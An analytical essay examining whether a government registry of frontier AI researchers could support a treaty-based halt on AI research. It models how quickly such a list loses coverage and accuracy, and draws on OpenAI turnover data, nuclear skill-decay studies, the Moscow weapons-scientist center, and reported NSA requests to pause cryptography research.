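The registry would mostly support other checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, and employment monitoring is not a separate entry. But interviews, lie-detector tests and surveillance of known high-risk people all depend on knowing who those people are and where to find them. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find a covert project, and a registry could narrow the search. If six people who had run very large training projects all left their jobs in the same month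 and turned up nowhere else, that would be worth investigating, but an analyst could notice it only if the registry was up to date.

### Who counts

Scher and colleagues think tracking researchers is feasible because few people can do frontier research. They started with the 2,708 names listed as contributors in six model reports: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count, so they estimate roughly 5,000 technical staff across all the top companies.

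The 2,708 names are an imperfect count of people with training know-how. Someone who moved from Meta to OpenAI between the two reports could appear twice, and contributor lists include people who did other work, such as the data annotators and compliance staff on DeepSeek's. The lists also leave out anyone who joined a lab after its report.

Scher and colleagues also cite a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They base this on a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at "sub-150".

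Zeki Data's count, which Nolan reported in August 2026, is much larger, at 20,900. It covers research scientists, research and machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff, but not managers or executives, some of whom know a lot about training models. The other figures in this table come from the draft agreement.

| Who is on the list | Approximate number |
|---|---|
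| People Luan would trust with a very large compute budget | Under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Names in six model reports | 2,708 |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Researchers and engineers at ten companies (Zeki) | 20,900 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

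Most of the gap between 5,000 and 20,900 must come from which companies and jobs each count includes. The counts are about nine months apart, and at 23% a year, the rate Nolan gives for the sector, 5,000 people would have grown to only about 5,800. A registry of 5,000 people would cover at most 24% of Zeki's population on its first day. A complete list that was never updated would take about six years to fall to that coverage at 27% annual growth, so the choice of whom to include can matter more than several years without an update.

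The draft's wording suggests a long list, because it covers people in areas "adjacent" to restricted research as well as those who have done it. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* restricts the design of better AI chips and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, so the list could include many chip engineers and academics. Scher now thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the relevant population, which is closer to Zeki's figure than to 5,000.

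### Wrong employers, missing people and public knowledge

A registry can go out of date because people on it change jobs, because new people acquire the know-how, or because the know-how becomes public. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Address accuracy is the share of people on the list whose recorded employer is still right. If a fraction q of them leave their employers each year, then after t years without an update:

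address accuracy = (1 − q)ᵗ

Coverage is the share of people who now have the know-how and are on the list. If the list was complete at the start and the number of such people grows by a fraction g each year, then:

coverage = 1 / (1 + g)ᵗ

Suppose a government lists all 1,000 people who can run a certain kind of training, along with their employers. Each year 10% of them change employers, and the number of people with the skill grows by 25%. After two years, 810 of the entries (81%) still give the right employer. But 1,562 people now have the skill, so the list covers only 64% of them, and just 52% are listed with the right employer.

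Both formulas assume steady rates. Since new employees tend to leave soonest, an old list may lose its accuracy more slowly than the formula predicts. A list that was incomplete at the start stays incomplete. If the first version included only 80% of the right people, its coverage after two years would be 0.80 × 64%, or 51%.

The formulas don't capture what happens when a lab publishes a method. If 100 people know a technique and a clear report lets 5,000 engineers use it, a registry that lists those 100 goes from covering 100% of the people who know it to 2% in a day or a few weeks. With reasoning training, this happened about four months after OpenAI's announcement, when DeepSeek published its method. Updating the registry more often can't fix that, so the government would have to list people who have a skill that is still scarce.

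### The 702 names at OpenAI

In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff signed an open letter supporting Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had just dismissed, and so inadvertently gave outsiders a dated list of employees. Ten months later, Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) reported that 41 of 702 signatories checked had left the company. The data company Live Data Technologies had compared their names with public employment records, including LinkedIn profiles.

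The list therefore still had the right employer for 661 of the 702 signatories, or 94%. If they left at a steady rate, about 7% left per year.

But over the same ten months OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700. The 661 signatories who remained made up only 39% of the staff, or less if the public records missed some departures. The list would still have contained few mistakes, but it would have left out more than a thousand employees.

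The 94% may be too high. About 70 employees did not sign the letter or were not on the version that Sherwood News used, and some well-known researchers who left in those months had not signed. Even if all 70 or so had left, a list of the full staff would have had 661 of 770 addresses right, or 86%. At the rate OpenAI loses new hires, a third within two years, about 85% of addresses would be right after ten months. Wrong addresses were the smaller problem under any of these assumptions.

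The 39% figure may overstate how much know-how the registry would miss, since the 1,700 employees included lawyers, sales staff and others who don't train models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. After ten months of growth at that rate, a list of technical staff that started out complete would still cover only 57% of them.

### How often the list would need updating

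The coverage formula also gives the longest safe interval between updates. If a government wants to keep at least 95% coverage, it must update the list before t reaches:

t = ln(1 / 0.95) / ln(1 + g)

Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by 27% a year, which gives an interval of 0.0513 / 0.239 = 0.215 years (about 2.6 months). OpenAI's has grown by 97% a year, which gives an interval of just under a month. The table also covers Anthropic and the whole sector, and includes a looser target of 80% for comparison.

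| | Yearly growth | Coverage after a year | Time until coverage falls to 95% | Time until coverage falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sector | 23% | 81% | 3.0 months | 12.9 months |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 79% | 2.6 months | 11.2 months |
| OpenAI | 97% | 51% | 0.9 months | 3.9 months |
| Anthropic | 152% | 40% | 0.7 months | 2.9 months |

A government that could tolerate 80% coverage would need to update its list of DeepMind staff only about once a year. The need for monthly updates comes from the very fast growth of two companies, which can't last long. After five years of 152% annual growth, Anthropic would have about 100 times as many researchers.

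These figures count every additional employee as someone who has just acquired the know-how, but many come from other leading labs. If those labs are also on the registry, the move only changes an existing entry. The table's update frequencies are therefore upper bounds, provided that at least as many people join a lab from other registered labs as leave it. This condition is needed because people who leave still have the know-how. For example, a lab with 100 researchers that loses 20 and hires 47 has grown by 27%, but if all 47 are new to the field, the number of people with the know-how has risen by 47.

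Anthropic probably meets this condition easily, since it hires far more people than it loses and attracts many who leave DeepMind. DeepMind hires only about two people for each one who leaves, so half of its recruits would have to come from registered labs to meet it. A registry of the whole sector avoids most of this problem, because moves between listed companies cancel out. Based on the sector's 23% figure, such a registry may need an update every three months, though Nolan describes the figure as growth in hiring, which may differ from growth in headcount.

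Frequent updates would not be much work. A registry of Zeki's 20,900 people, growing 23% a year, would add about 400 names a month. If 12% of them change employers each year, it would also need about 200 corrections a month. A small office could process that many if someone sent it the information.

### Reports from employers

These calculations assume periodic updates, but a law could instead require employers to report each arrival or departure within a few days, since they know the day it happens. The list would then never be more than a few days old, whatever the growth rate.

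That would solve most of the problem at companies that obey the law. Scher expects a treaty to require high-risk organisations and people to declare themselves and accept monitoring, and labs such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would be obvious candidates. Knowing when someone leaves would also be useful. If 12% of 5,000 listed people left their jobs each year, that would be 600 people. If 40% of them went somewhere other than the main rival labs, as DeepMind's leavers did, investigators would have about 240 people a year to trace, most of whom would probably have joined a university or an ordinary company.

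However, a secret project would not report its staff. The registry would show that someone had left a declared lab but not where they had gone, and it would never show people the project had trained itself. Continuous reporting would therefore be least complete for the employers the registry is meant to find. A government-backed project could also make false reports, for example by keeping its researchers listed as university employees.

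An up-to-date registry is also more dangerous to the people on it. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression and surveillance, and that the measures could leak sensitive information. A hidden project that obtained the registry would know whom to recruit and where they currently work. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. That argument depends on their case that the halt is necessary, so someone who doubts that case has little reason to accept the surveillance.

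### A list of 150 people

Another reply is that most of the growth doesn't matter. A lab that doubles its staff may still depend on the same few people to decide how to train its largest model. If Luan is right that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge compute budget, a government could follow them individually. If this core grew by 10% a year, a list of its members would cover at least 95% of them for six and a half months. At 5%, it would do so for just over a year.

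The core researchers change employers often, at least at OpenAI. By September 2024, only three of its 11 cofounders were still there, including one on extended leave, Sherwood News reported. The company was founded in 2015, so about 14% of the remaining cofounders left each year on average. But this turnover hardly matters for such a short list, because journalists report the moves of famous researchers within days.

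It is much harder to know whether the list contains the right people. Luan was describing the people he would trust with a great deal of money, not everyone who could do the job. An investor wants someone likely to succeed at the first attempt, but a government running a secret project may accept several failures and so manage with less experienced people, as Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 suggests. The list would have to be longer to include these people, who are also more likely to be new to the field.

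Compiling a list of core researchers also requires knowing every lab that has them. An American official who asked Silicon Valley executives in 2023 to name the people who mattered would probably not have heard of DeepSeek's researchers. A list might stay accurate for the established labs but miss important researchers at a new or little-known one.

### What a halt would change

The growth rates in the table come from a boom period, but Article IX would operate during a halt. If training frontier models is banned, people can't gain experience of it, and g should fall towards zero. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A registry that was complete on the first day might then keep high coverage for years.

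This is the strongest reply for experience of very large runs, but it is weaker for knowledge of new methods. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers created about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. A small group could therefore break the research ban and learn a good deal using only hardware the agreement allows.

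The draft would also ban teaching and publishing restricted research, but people would still have the courses, reports and code they had already downloaded. They could also learn from the models that remain in use, unless someone monitored what those models helped with. Scher thinks AI systems may be doing much or all of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. If so, a covert project would need chips and a capable model, and a list of human researchers would be of little use in identifying who could run one.

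During a halt, the list of names would stop growing, but the addresses would go out of date faster. Scher and colleagues recognise that thousands of researchers would have to find other work. If 40% changed employers in the first year, only 60% of the addresses would still be correct, compared with 94% for the OpenAI signatories after ten months. A secret project would also find it easiest to recruit during this period. The registry would need its most frequent updates at the start of the halt, when the new agencies had the least experience.

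The government has to compile the list before the halt or very soon after it begins, because employers may then close and their staff may scatter. If negotiations took two years while the number of people with the know-how grew by 27% a year, a list made at the start would include only 62% of those people when the treaty took effect.

### Skill that fades

Some names might safely come off the list after a few years, because people lose skills they don't use. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if one generation of weapons designers did not pass its skill on to the next, anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to partly reinvent it. They thought that even a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of this loss. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of tacit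 knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi present evidence that building a bomb took more than a written design. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. By the 1990s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but told the sociologists that the programs could not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left, and their number was falling as people retired.

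These cases give some support to a registry, because they suggest that the people matter even when rivals have the documents. They also suggest that a halt would gradually reduce the number of people worth tracking. But the Soviet and British teams were learning the skill for the first time, so the cases show how slowly it spread rather than how quickly anyone forgot it. The four years also include the time needed to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war. For AI, the equivalent obstacle would be getting chips.

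AI engineers could keep in practice more easily than nuclear bomb designers, who can't test even a small bomb on their own. Someone with a few chips can train a small language model in an afternoon. The skill of running very large clusters would probably fade first, though logs of earlier runs and help from AI agents could speed up relearning.

The nuclear comparison also has a limit, because MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent. A hidden AI project might similarly settle for an inefficient training run. Removing people from the registry because their skills were out of date would be riskier if the worry was a project repeating something from several years earlier than if it was a project at the frontier.

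### Keeping track of Soviet weapons scientists

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set it up because they feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. It opened in 1994.

The center kept in touch with scientists by paying them. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, explain that a research institute proposed a peaceful project and named the scientists who would work on it, with their specialities and experience. If the host government and the countries funding the center approved, the center paid the scientists' salaries directly into their bank accounts. By 1998 it had funded 593 projects involving 21,000 scientists and engineers. The pay gave scientists a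 good reason to supply accurate details. Senior ones later earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4.

Yet the center never had a complete list of the people it was meant to reach. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all were. Estimates ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. About 6,500 of them, between 9% and 22% depending on the estimate, worked on American-funded projects in 2000, at the Moscow center or a similar one in Ukraine.

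The payments also did not show what the scientists did the rest of the time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on the American-funded projects, and some spent only a few days. Auditors had no right to ask about their other work. Even a registry with every address correct could have the same weakness, because knowing that someone works for a university does not show what they do there.

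The centers also depended on the host governments. The State Department could not verify the scientists' weapons experience itself and relied on their governments to certify it. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry submitted no proposals, so the department had no access to their scientists. In 2011 Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Moscow center, according to *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, a book by one of the center's founders.

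Deciding who counted was also a problem. In 2007 GAO reviewed 97 projects in a sister programme run by the US Department of Energy and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in them had not claimed any weapons experience. An AI registry that offered benefits could similarly attract people who know little about training frontier models. If it brought only restrictions, people would have a reason to stay off it.

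The center could still succeed without finding everyone, because its goal was to keep scientists at home in peaceful jobs. Alessi and Lehman credit it with preventing a mass departure, though they admit that "some people have their price". A registry meant to reveal a secret project needs much higher coverage, since the project may recruit exactly the people who are missing. The center is therefore better evidence for paying researchers to do other work than for tracking them all.

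### A closed team for code-breaking research

A government can also try to limit who works on a subject from now on, instead of listing everyone who has worked on it. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with it.

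*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

If the reports are right, such an arrangement would avoid much of the trouble with a general registry. The team is small, its employers know who is on it, and nobody joins without approval, so a list of its members could be kept complete and correct every day. But the government would also need to list people who worked on the subject before the restriction, because they still know what they learned.

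OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so even a perfect list of one lab's team would have missed the other team. VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. When several labs are close to the same result, whether it is a new training method or a way to break a code, confining the people who have already reached it does little to stop the next group from finding it.
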